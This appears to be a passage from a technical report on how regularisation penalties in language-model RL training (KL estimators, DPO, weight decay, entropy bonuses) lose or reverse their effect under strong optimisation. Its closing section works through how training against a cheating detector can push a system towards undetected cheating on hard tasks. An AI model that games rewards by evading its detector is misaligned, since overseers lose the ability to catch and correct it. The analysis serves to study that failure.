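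The KL penalty acts like early stopping, which lowers performance if training has not yet reached its peak but raises it if training would otherwise have run well past that point. When runs with and without the penalty are compared at equal numbers of training steps, the penalty therefore hurts at first and helps later. This is the opposite of the reversal this report covers, in which a penalty helps at first and hurts under strong optimisation pressure.

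### Training beyond the peak

Gao and colleagues' policies exploited a learned reward model. A program that checks answers against known solutions is harder to exploit, but training on such checks can also go on too long. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on problems with checkable answers. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on AIME24, the 30 questions from a 2024 American mathematics competition, peaked at 37.1% after 140 steps and then fell.

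To find out whether a KL penalty would prevent the fall in accuracy, the researchers resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference policy, and tried different penalty weights (β). (When they used the original base model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly.) Without a penalty, accuracy began to fall at once. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it fell later, and at 0.1 it improved briefly first. With β at 1.0, it stayed stable but stopped improving. The weights that failed to prevent the fall include 0.001, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1.

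At weights up to 0.1, the KL penalty lost its effect over time. The penalised runs did better than the unpenalised run while the penalty delayed their collapse, but then they collapsed too. A reversal would require them to end up worse than the unpenalised run, and Huang and colleagues do not report that any did. They treat the run at β = 1.0 as a failure because it learned nothing more, but it did better than the unpenalised run because it kept the accuracy that the unpenalised run lost.

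Huang and colleagues chose the starting checkpoint for its AIME24 score, and each question on that test is worth 3.3 percentage points. Chance alone would therefore produce a small drop in the score afterwards, but not a lasting collapse.

After 100 steps of resumed training, runs with a higher β had a much lower reverse KL from the reference policy, but their forward KL had fallen much less. The researchers attribute this to the reverse KL being "mode-seeking", which means that it only lightly penalises a policy for abandoning outputs the reference policy would produce. The policy could therefore settle on a few shortcuts that worked on the training problems and drop solutions that would have worked on new ones.

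### Dropping solutions at little cost

Suppose a reference policy has 41 methods for solving a type of problem. It uses one 60% of the time and each of the other 40 just 1% of the time. Training then shifts probability from the 40 rare methods to the common one.

| Probability left to each rarer method | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (unchanged) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
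| 0.000001 | 0.51 | 3.38 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.51 | 6.14 |

The reverse KL never exceeds 0.51, however rare the 40 methods become. A policy that keeps only a share p of the reference policy's probability, and scales it up to 1, has a reverse KL of −ln p, and here p is 0.6. The reverse KL therefore depends on the combined probability of the dropped methods, not on how many there are.

At β = 0.1, the penalty for dropping all 40 methods is 0.051. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the change raises the total reward when it improves accuracy on the training problems by more than 5.1 percentage points. That threshold is 0.05 points at β = 0.001 and 51 points at β = 1.0.

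The loss shows up when a problem needs one of the rarer methods. The probability that at least one of 16 attempts uses a rarer method is 99.97% for the reference policy and about 0.06% for the policy in the third row.

### Whether lost coverage explains the collapse

The example shows that a policy can drop solutions while incurring only a small KL penalty, but the penalty does not itself push the policy to drop them. Under the optimal policy, two outputs with equal rewards have the same relative probabilities as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use this result in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that "mode-seeking" is a poor guide to what KL-penalised training does. A correct solution that was rare under the reference policy stays rare relative to other correct solutions, but it does not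 become rarer.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses right-or-wrong rewards. As β goes to zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers removed, so it keeps every correct solution. If training drops correct solutions, either it has not reached the best policy or the model cannot represent that policy.

Dymetman shows the second possibility in an example small enough to calculate exactly. The outputs are the 27 possible three-symbol sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The reference policy is right about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each symbol from only the one before it, so it cannot make the third symbol depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating a symbol. At β = 0.1, it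 put 97% on 000 alone, although there are nine correct sequences. A less restricted model, which could represent the ideal policy, also collapsed at small β when trained by gradient descent.

In that example, the reward creates the pressure to collapse, because the few sequences that the model can reliably produce earn the most. The penalty opposes this pressure but is too weak to matter. This would be a loss of effect, which fits the failure of Huang and colleagues' smaller weights. But a language model is far more flexible than Dymetman's model, and nobody has shown that the same limitation caused the collapse in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

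Nor does a large forward KL prove that a policy has lost good solutions, because dropping wrong answers raises it too. For a reference policy that is right 37% of the time, the distances at the exact optimum are:

| β | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 62 |

None of these policies has dropped one correct solution in favour of another, yet at the two smaller weights the forward KL is much larger than the reverse KL. Huang and colleagues' measurements differ from the table in one respect. They found that a larger β mainly cut the reverse KL, whereas in the table, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the forward KL and leaves the reverse KL almost unchanged. Huang and colleagues' policies were evidently not at the optimum after 100 steps, but the measurements still don't distinguish the loss of good solutions from the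 loss of bad ones.

The choice of estimator also complicates the account that blames the reverse KL. Their main runs used the k3 estimator, whose gradient is on average that of the forward KL, while the runs in their appendix used k2, whose gradient is on average correct for the reverse KL, as Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. That account therefore has to rest on the k2 runs. Those runs collapsed, so a reverse KL penalty does fail here, but the k3 runs failed in the same way, which suggests that the direction of the KL was not the main cause.

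Finally, a policy can lose coverage and still become more accurate. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write SQL queries with a reverse KL penalty. The model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 42.4% to 60.0%, while its pass@16, the share of problems on which at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, fell from 75.0% to 71.8%. AIME24 accuracy in the ARMOR experiments is an average over single attempts, so lost coverage would lower it only if the remaining solutions were also worse on new problems. Pass@16 scores for the collapsed runs would help test this, but Huang and colleagues give them only for the best checkpoints and for their own method.

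Lost coverage is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but their evidence does not establish it. The evidence for the collapse under the usual penalty weights is much stronger than the evidence for its cause.

### A penalty that did worse than none

Li and colleagues also tested their models on mathematics, where the reverse KL penalty sometimes hurt performance. The table gives pass@k scores as percentages, with k between 8 and 64 on the mathematics tests.

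| Model and training | Test | Before training | GRPO, no KL penalty | Reverse KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SQL | SQL | 75.0 | 67.7 | 71.8 |
| Llama, SQL | Mathematics | 60.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 |
| Llama, mathematics | Mathematics | 55.1 | 51.8 | 49.6 |
| Qwen, mathematics | Mathematics | 65.4 | 67.7 | 68.0 |

After training on SQL, the penalised model kept more of its SQL coverage than the unpenalised one but lost more of its mathematics. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the reverse KL ties the model too closely to the training task. The mathematics results vary by test, however. The penalised model scored ten points lower on AIME24, but that is a difference of only three questions, and it did better on a set of college problems, by 41.1% to 38.4%. Its lower score on olympiad problems, 33.8% against 41.8%, is stronger evidence of a loss.

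This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a reversal, because the penalised model did worse than an unpenalised one. But the comparison is between tasks, uses one penalty weight and does not measure how the gap grew. Scores from a series of checkpoints with and without the penalty could show whether it helped with mathematics early in SQL training and hurt later, which would be a reversal. Li and colleagues report that diversity collapsed late in training under both GRPO and the reverse KL penalty, which suggests that the penalty lost its effect on the trained task.

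### Reference samples in each batch

Huang and colleagues' remedy, ARMOR, drops the KL penalty and instead adds one correct answer from the reference policy, which they call an anchor, to each group of answers that DAPO scores against one another. The reference policy has up to four attempts per question to produce an anchor, which increases the amount of sampling by about 25%.

A policy trained only on its own answers cannot reinforce a solution that it no longer produces. In the example with 41 methods, the policy that gives each rarer method a probability of one in a million would use a rarer method only about once in 25,000 answers. If all the methods succeed equally often, an anchor would use a rarer method 40% of the time.

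The second part of ARMOR changes how far one update can move the policy. DAPO stops reinforcing an output once its probability has risen by 28% within an update. ARMOR applies this limit to a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, so outputs with a high probability under the reference policy can rise further. With the mixture used for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (15 parts current policy to 1 part reference), a word whose probability has fallen from 50% under the reference policy to 1% can rise to 2.2% in one update instead of 1.28%.

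Huang and colleagues continued training two models from their best checkpoints. QAE, in the second row, is another reinforcement-learning algorithm. The figures are average accuracies in per cent, before and after the continued training.

| Model and algorithm | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 37.1 → 43.0 | 15.2 → 18.1 | 69.4 → 76.1 | 38.3 → 42.5 |
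| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 39.8 → 41.6 | 16.0 → 16.2 | 73.5 → 76.6 | 40.8 → 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 37.0 → 48.1 | 28.1 → 34.5 | 71.7 → 80.4 | 49.9 → 56.3 |

Huang and colleagues chose every checkpoint by its AIME24 score, so the other results are better evidence. The gains with DAPO persist in those results, and average pass@16 on the three mathematics tests rose from 60.5% to 62.3% for the first model and from 70.6% to 72.2% for the second. The gains with QAE are small, and the science score fell. They attribute the fall partly to QAE, which gives about 80% of answers no weight and so can discard the anchors.

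Training with only the method's anchors was stable but reached a lower peak, while training with only the mixture raised AIME24 accuracy above 40% before it later collapsed. Widening DAPO's limit by a fixed amount did not reproduce the mixture's gains. Periodically resetting the reference policy to the current one raised the peak further.

It is less clear that anchors work by preserving solutions the policy would otherwise lose. ARMOR also recovered when training restarted from step 200, after the collapse, with the degraded policy as the first source of anchors. If that policy had already lost the useful solutions, its anchors could not have restored many of them. Some of the gain may also come from ARMOR skipping any question that the reference policy fails in all four attempts, which changes the training problems as well as the answers.

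Li and colleagues found independent support for training on reference samples. For each question their Llama model already got right in at least six of eight attempts, they stored a correct answer and used a forward KL penalty to discourage the new policy from making that answer less likely. They applied no KL penalty to the harder questions. After SQL training, the model scored 61.0% on mathematics, about the same as before training, compared with 48.5% under the reverse KL. The two methods differ in both the direction of the KL and the questions it covers, so the effect of direction alone is unclear. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that a forward KL penalty does not by itself guarantee coverage of all good solutions.

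### Entropy bonuses

Developers could also try to prevent collapse without any reference policy, by rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With N possible outputs,

$$H(\pi)=\log N-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform}),$$

so an entropy bonus is a reverse KL penalty whose reference policy gives every output the same probability, sensible or not. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared the two on a summarisation task. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters against a learned reward model, and a separate language model judged the summaries.

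A KL penalty with β = 0.05 kept training stable at all three model sizes. At the same learning rate, the runs with an entropy bonus over-optimised at every model size, whatever the bonus weight. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model trained well with the bonus, but about equally well without it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised with all six bonus weights even at a twentieth of the original rate.

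A KL penalty and an entropy bonus differ in how they affect outputs that the reference policy would almost never produce. Suppose the trained policy gives a fluent summary and a nonsense string the same probability, while the reference policy gives the summary a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ and the nonsense e⁻²⁰⁰. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty lowers the reward of the nonsense by 7.5 relative to the summary. An entropy bonus is the same for both if they are equally long, so it does nothing to bring the policy back once it drifts towards nonsense.

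Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the bonus to penalise entropy. This prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, where the bonus had failed, but it gave no stable improvement at 2.8 billion parameters. The result suggests that the bonus contributed to the smallest model's collapse, although it compares the bonus with its opposite rather than with no bonus. Each setting had only one run, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model was less stable than both the smaller and larger models, so some of the differences may be chance.

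The entropy bonus's effect did not reverse in these experiments, because the bonus had given no clear benefit at low pressure. The KL penalty's success does not contradict the ARMOR results. The KL distance in those runs rose quickly at first and then slowly, much as Gao and colleagues' comparison with early stopping would predict, and training ended after about one pass through the data.

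## Penalties that training does not enforce as written

A penalty affects training only through its gradient, the rate at which the penalty changes as each parameter changes. The gradient the software computes can differ from that of the written formula, in which case an estimated KL penalty may apply no restraint or the wrong one. The KL penalty built into direct preference optimisation sets no limit when the recorded choices are unanimous. In networks with normalisation layers, a penalty on the size of the weights changes only how fast the network learns.

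### Estimating the KL divergence

A language model can write far too many texts for anyone to compute a KL divergence exactly, so developers estimate it from samples. For an output y sampled from the policy π, let ℓ be log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The three common estimators are

$$k_1=\ell,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell.$$

k1 and k3 both equal the reverse KL when averaged over the policy's outputs, because e^(−ℓ) averages 1. GRPO uses k3, which is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than k1. The average of k2 only approximates the reverse KL, but the approximation is good when the two policies are close.

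An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong average gradient. If developers add it to the loss, the software differentiates the number for each sampled output. It ignores the fact that changing the policy also changes which outputs come up. The average gradients are

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_1]&=\sum_y\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\sum_y\pi=0,\\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_2]&=\sum_y\pi\,\ell\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}),\\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_3]&=-\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\,\|\,\pi).\end{aligned}$$

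The first line is zero because probabilities sum to 1. The second is the reverse-KL gradient, because applying the product rule to Σπℓ gives this sum plus the zero from the first line. In the third, the factor e^(−ℓ) turns an average over the new policy into one over the reference policy, which gives the forward-KL gradient.

The table shows gradients for the earlier case, in which the reference policy gives A 99% and B 1%, and the new policy gives each 50%. The gradients are with respect to the log-odds of B, so a positive value makes B less likely, as the penalty should.

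| Estimator in the loss | If A is sampled | If B is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| k2 | +0.34 | +1.96 | +1.15 |
| k3 | +0.49 | +0.49 | +0.49 |

k1 discourages whichever output came up. Over many samples this cancels, leaving noise and no restraint, and a larger β only adds more noise.

Language models write one token at a time, and developers apply the estimator at each token. k3 then gives the forward-KL gradient for the next token, but only after openings that the new policy wrote, so it does not protect continuations of openings that the policy no longer writes. Even k2, applied this way, misses part of the reverse-KL gradient, because an early token also affects the KL divergence at later tokens.

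Training with k3 in the loss has a different optimum from training with the reverse KL. Tang and Munos give it in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Each output's probability is βπ_ref(y)/(c − r̂(y)), where β is the penalty weight and the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. If output A has a reward of 0 and output B a reward of 1, k3 raises B's probability from 1% to 10% at β = 1 and to 90% at β = 0.1. The reverse KL would raise it to 2.7% and 99.6%. So k3 restrains training less than the reverse KL when the penalty weight is large, and more when it is small.

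That is true on average, but a single batch may behave quite differently. Suppose B's probability has reached 99.9%. The average k3 gradient is 0.99, and almost all of it comes from the one sample in a thousand that is A, whose gradient is 988. A batch of 256 samples has a 77% chance of containing no A, in which case the penalty does almost nothing, but if A does appear, the update is very large.

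Tang and Munos's experiments show that the error in k3 matters more as the policy moves away from the reference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics at β = 0.001, k2 and k3 gave almost the same reward at each KL distance. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the two policies started far apart. In that experiment, k2 steadily reduced the reverse KL, while k3 made little progress.

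### Putting the estimator in the reward

Developers can instead subtract the estimate from each output's reward. Reinforcement learning multiplies the reward by ∇log π, so the penalty's average gradient is the average of the estimate times ∇log π. For k1, this is the reverse-KL gradient. For k3, it is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, so training lowers the reverse KL but raises the forward KL.

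The reason is that k3 is positive whether an output has become too common or too rare. As a deduction from the reward, it discourages both, and discouraging an output that is already too rare makes it rarer still. In the two-output case:

| Probability of B | k3 for A | k3 for B | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 2.93 | pulls the policy back |
| 84% | 3.4 | 3.4 | almost none |
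| 99.9% | 982 | 3.6 | pushes the policy further away |

At 99.9%, the penalty is over 250 times as large for the output that the reference policy nearly always gives.

This can produce a reversal. If B's proxy reward is 1 higher than A's, β is 0.1, and training follows the average gradient in small steps, the penalised policy at first moves towards B more slowly than an unpenalised one. Both give B a probability of about 96% after the same number of steps, and from then on the penalised policy gives B the higher probability. If B is a reward hack, the penalty therefore makes the true value higher at first and lower later than it would be without the penalty. The harm here is small because A has only about 4% of the probability left to lose, and using k1 in the reward would not cause it.

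In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with checkable answers, at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used RLOO, which scores each of five answers against the average of the other four.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | zero | unstable for Llama at every weight except 0.1, and for Qwen at some weights |
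| k3 in the reward | reverse KL minus forward KL | partial or complete collapse for both models at every weight |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL at each token | stable |
| k1 in the reward | reverse KL | stable |

Where k1 in the loss was stable, the results resembled those with no penalty, as expected from the zero average. Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward gave the more accurate models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 16% and 4% for Llama. Shah and colleagues also measured forward KL and entropy during training, but neither explained the difference.

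Even a penalty with a correct gradient may not be worth using. Both stable configurations did worse as β increased. In a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, Qwen3-4B did best with no KL penalty. An answer checker supplied the reward in all these runs, so there were fewer reward errors for a penalty to guard against. The collapses show that a badly implemented penalty can be worse than none, but they do not establish a reversal, because Shah and colleagues do not report that the penalty helped at an earlier stage.

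### Old samples, group scores and clipping

The k1 gradient's zero average depends on sampling from the current policy. Large training runs often use samples from a slightly older version to avoid waiting for new ones. If the older policy gave B a probability of 50% and the current one gives it 60%, the average k1 gradient is −0.1, which raises B's probability further. In general, k1 in the loss pushes the policy away from the version that produced the samples, regardless of the reference policy. Using older samples also makes k1 in the reward inexact.

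Weighting each sample by the ratio of its current to its old probability would correct this, but that ratio varies enormously for long texts. Developers usually weight each token separately instead, which corrects the problem only partly. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with three levels of delay on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, at β = 0.005. Training was stable with the KL penalty as k3 in the loss or k1 in the reward, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty.

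GRPO can distort the penalty even when k1 is in the reward. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only because of the penalty, and the division scales those differences up to a standard deviation of 1. β cancels out, so the penalty is as strong at β = 0.001 as at β = 1. As the model improves, more groups contain only right answers.

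In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the penalty inside GRPO's reward and saw training collapse in all three Qwen3 models they tried. They attribute the collapse to this normalisation. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, which may be why Shah and colleagues' runs did not collapse. Yao and colleagues' correction, FRPO, computes GRPO's score from the reward alone. For each token, it then subtracts β times the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the text. This sum also includes the penalties on later tokens, which a token-level loss omits.

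Their pass@16 scores on AIME24 and AIME25, in per cent, were:

| Model | Test | No KL penalty | k3 in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME24 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME25 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME24 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME25 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

The usual loss-side penalty did better than no penalty on all six tests for the 4-billion-parameter model, and worse on all six for the 30-billion-parameter model. This is consistent with an effect that reverses as capability increases, but the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained on three tests and lost on three. The largest model also has a different architecture, which uses only part of the network for each token. Three models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

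The estimators behave even less alike in diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over several passes. These models do not give the exact probability of a text, so training uses an approximation of the whole sequence's probability. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, compared the three estimators on Sudoku. With k1, the reward rose at first, then fluctuated sharply and fell to zero about midway through training. The KL estimate became negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. With k3, the reward stayed low and the gradient occasionally spiked to extreme values. With k2, training was stable and reached the highest reward.

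The spikes come from the exponential in k3. If the log-probability of each of 200 tokens has fallen by 0.1 nats, the exponent for the whole sequence is 20 and k3 is about 485 million, while k2 is 200. Applying k3 token by token avoids such large values, which is why k3 can be stable in ordinary language models.

Developers also control extreme values by clipping ℓ to between −τ and τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that this reduces sampling noise but leaves a mismatch with the intended penalty that more data does not remove. The mismatch matters most under strong optimisation. At β = 0.1 and τ = 5, the penalty can subtract at most 0.5 from an output's reward, however improbable the output was under the reference policy. A hack that gains more than 0.5 therefore still yields a net gain, and the penalty on it stops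 growing once ℓ exceeds τ.

In on-policy training, putting k1 in the reward gives the right gradient, as does putting k2 in the loss with the later penalties added. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss also works, even for k3. Algorithms that divide by a group's standard deviation should add the penalty after the division.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, of which people preferred one, y_w, to the other, y_l. Its KL penalty is implicit. Solving the formula for the best policy for the reward gives r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. The difference in reward between the two answers is therefore βΔ, with

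$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l)}.$$

Δ measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, people prefer y_w with probability σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). DPO fits the policy to the recorded choices by minimising −log σ(βΔ).

If a share q of people prefer y_w, the average loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = q, or

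$$\Delta=\frac1\beta\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

As q approaches 1, DPO's target for the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one goes to infinity for every β. When preferences are unanimous, the loss therefore pushes DPO to make the rejected answer infinitely less likely relative to the preferred one, and β affects only how quickly the loss flattens out.

Unanimity in the data is common even when people disagree. Most datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, so a preference that 75% of people share looks the same as one that everybody shares. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified the problem and proposed a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO):

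$$\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Its minimum is at Δ = 1/(2β) when preferences are unanimous, and at (2q − 1)/(2β) in general. The best values of Δ under the two losses are:

| Share preferring y_w | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 11.0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 46.0 | 0.49 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 0.50 | 5.0 |

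*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also argue that a separate reward model itself regularises. A fitted reward model usually gives finite rewards even for unanimous choices, so a KL penalty can limit the policy. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model.

However, IPO does not restore the full KL penalty. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, not either probability itself. If both answers become a thousand times less likely, Δ stays the same and so does the loss, in DPO as well as IPO. The lost probability has to go to other answers, possibly ones the reference policy would hardly ever give.

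In practice, DPO training stops before Δ becomes infinite. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this by supposing that learning on a pair effectively ends when the gradient, βσ(−βΔ), falls below some tolerance t. Noise, a falling learning rate and the length of the run all contribute to t. Training then stops at

$$\Delta=\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{t}-1\Big).$$

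At β = 0.1, the shift is 22 for t = 0.01, 46 for t = 0.001 and 69 for t = 0.0001. It keeps growing with more thorough training, slowly but without limit. Ending training is what restrains the policy, much as in Gao and colleagues' comparison of a KL penalty with early stopping.

The formula also predicts that a smaller β does not always allow more drift. The gradient starts at β/2, so if β is below 2t the policy never moves. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The final KL distance was highest, at 0.83 nats per token, with β = 0.002. It was 0.54 with β = 0.01, and with the smallest β, 0.0005, the policy stayed close to the reference. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly hide this effect. Runs with nearly identical losses could differ several-fold in KL distance, so the loss does not measure how far a policy has drifted.

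Kruzhilov's own loss makes the size of the update independent of β, so developers can set the two separately. It has the same optimum as DPO, so the infinite target remains. IPO removes that target but needs its own learning rate, because its initial gradient is 1/β, which is 200 times DPO's at β = 0.1.

DPO's penalty loses its effect as optimisation pressure grows, but the effect does not reverse. The same loss would also push the odds towards infinity without the reference policy, which only determines where the shift starts.

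### Weight decay with normalisation layers

Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of weights, so each step of gradient descent also shrinks the weights slightly. In a simple model, smaller weights make the function less sensitive to its inputs. But many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. Doubling all the weights that feed such a layer doubles the signals, but the layer undoes the doubling, so the network computes the same function.

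Weight decay on these weights therefore cannot make the function simpler. Training can reduce the penalty as far as it likes by shrinking w, at no cost in accuracy. The penalty still has an effect, because the same gradient step turns a short vector further than a long one. If the loss L satisfies L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c, differentiating gives

$$\nabla L(cw)=\frac1c\nabla L(w),\qquad w\cdot\nabla L(w)=0.$$

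Halving the weights doubles the gradient, and also doubles the effect of a given step on the direction of w. With a learning rate η, the effective step size is

$$\eta_{\rm eff}=\frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

The second equation means that the gradient is always at right angles to w, so a gradient step on its own can only lengthen the weights. Without decay, they grow and learning slows down. With decay, growth and shrinkage eventually balance. Writing g for the size of the gradient at ‖w‖ = 1, the balance for small ηλ is

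$$2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2=\frac{\eta^2g^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta_{\rm eff}\,g=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

The left side of the last equation is the angle, in radians, by which the weights turn at each step. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it is 0.01, or about 0.6 degrees. Multiplying λ by 100 raises the angle to 5.7 degrees, so a developer who increases weight decay to restrain the network in effect raises its learning rate.

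More decay destabilises training when it makes the effective step η_eff too large for the curvature of the loss. If h is the greatest curvature at ‖w‖ = 1, gradient descent near a minimum is stable only while η_eff h is below 2. Above that, each step overshoots by more than the last. At the balance point, this limits λ to about 2g²/(ηh²), so the safe amount of decay falls as the gradient shrinks.

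Late in training, once a network fits its training data almost perfectly, g is close to zero and nothing offsets the shrinkage. The effective step then grows like e^(2ηλs) over s steps. At the settings above, it increases tenfold in about 23,000 steps, or in 2,300 if the decay is ten times stronger. When the effective step passes the limit, the loss jumps, the large gradients make the weights larger again, and the cycle can repeat.

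This failure grows with optimisation pressure and could reverse the penalty's effect. Weight decay helps at first by keeping the effective step size from shrinking, but later makes it too large. A run without decay cannot fail this way, because its weights never get shorter. The algebra does not determine whether the true value ends up lower, because that depends on how well the network recovers from each jump.

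The result is exact only for weights that feed directly into a normalisation layer and are trained with plain gradient descent. Most language models place their normalisation layers elsewhere, so the result only partly applies to them. Adaptive optimisers also rescale small gradients, which makes the late growth in step size less likely.

Developers can avoid the problem by resetting these weights to a fixed length after every update and choosing the step size directly. If they keep the decay, lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduces both the effective step and how fast it grows. To simplify the function itself, developers must penalise something that affects the network's output, such as the weights of a final layer with no normalisation after it.

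## Penalties that depend on a detector

Developers often use a detector to penalise cheating, such as a classifier, a second language model acting as a judge, or a probe that reads the network's internal activations. Even a correctly implemented penalty applies only to outputs that the detector flags. The detector's mistakes therefore affect how much reward each behaviour receives, and so which behaviour training favours.

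### Easy and hard tasks

Suppose a system can take an open shortcut that earns 1.0. A detector catches it 80% of the time, and each time the system receives a penalty of 1.5, so the shortcut earns 1.0 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.2 on average. A variant that the detector never catches earns 0.6 because it takes more effort. Honest work earns 0.9 on easy tasks, where it usually succeeds, and 0.3 on hard ones.

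| Option | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Open shortcut | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Undetected variant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Honest work, easy task | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest work, hard task | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Without the penalty, the open shortcut is the best option on every task. The penalty makes honest work best on easy tasks, but it makes the undetected variant of the shortcut best on hard ones.

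As in the earlier three-option example, a larger fine doesn't change this. Any fine above 0.125 makes honest work the best option on easy tasks, and any fine above 0.5 makes the variant the best option on hard ones. At a fine of 1.5, the detector would have to catch the variant more than 20% of the time for honest work to be the best option on hard tasks.

If the search is too weak to find the variant, the penalty works on every task, because even on a hard task honest work earns 0.3, while the open shortcut earns −0.2.

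### Hidden cheating and reversal

Whether the switch to hidden cheating is a reversal depends on what developers do with the detector after training. Suppose each cheat that reaches users does one unit of harm. If nobody checks the outputs, a hidden cheat does as much harm as an open one. Under strong search, the penalty then makes cheating on hard tasks harder to see but does not change the total harm from those tasks, and it still reduces harm on easy ones.

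Suppose developers also run the detector on finished outputs and discard whatever it flags. Without the penalty, the system cheats openly on every task, and the detector misses 20% of the cheats. With the penalty and a strong search, the system cheats only on hard tasks, but the detector misses all of those cheats.

| Share of hard tasks | Harm per task without penalty | With penalty, weak search | With penalty, strong search |
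|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under strong search, the penalty still helps when 10% of tasks are hard, but it more than doubles the harm when 50% are. The effect reverses once the share of hard tasks exceeds the share of open cheats that the detector misses, so a reversal is more likely with a detector that is very good at catching open cheating. Training against such a detector also destroys much of its value for screening outputs.

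### Lower and upper bounds on a useful penalty

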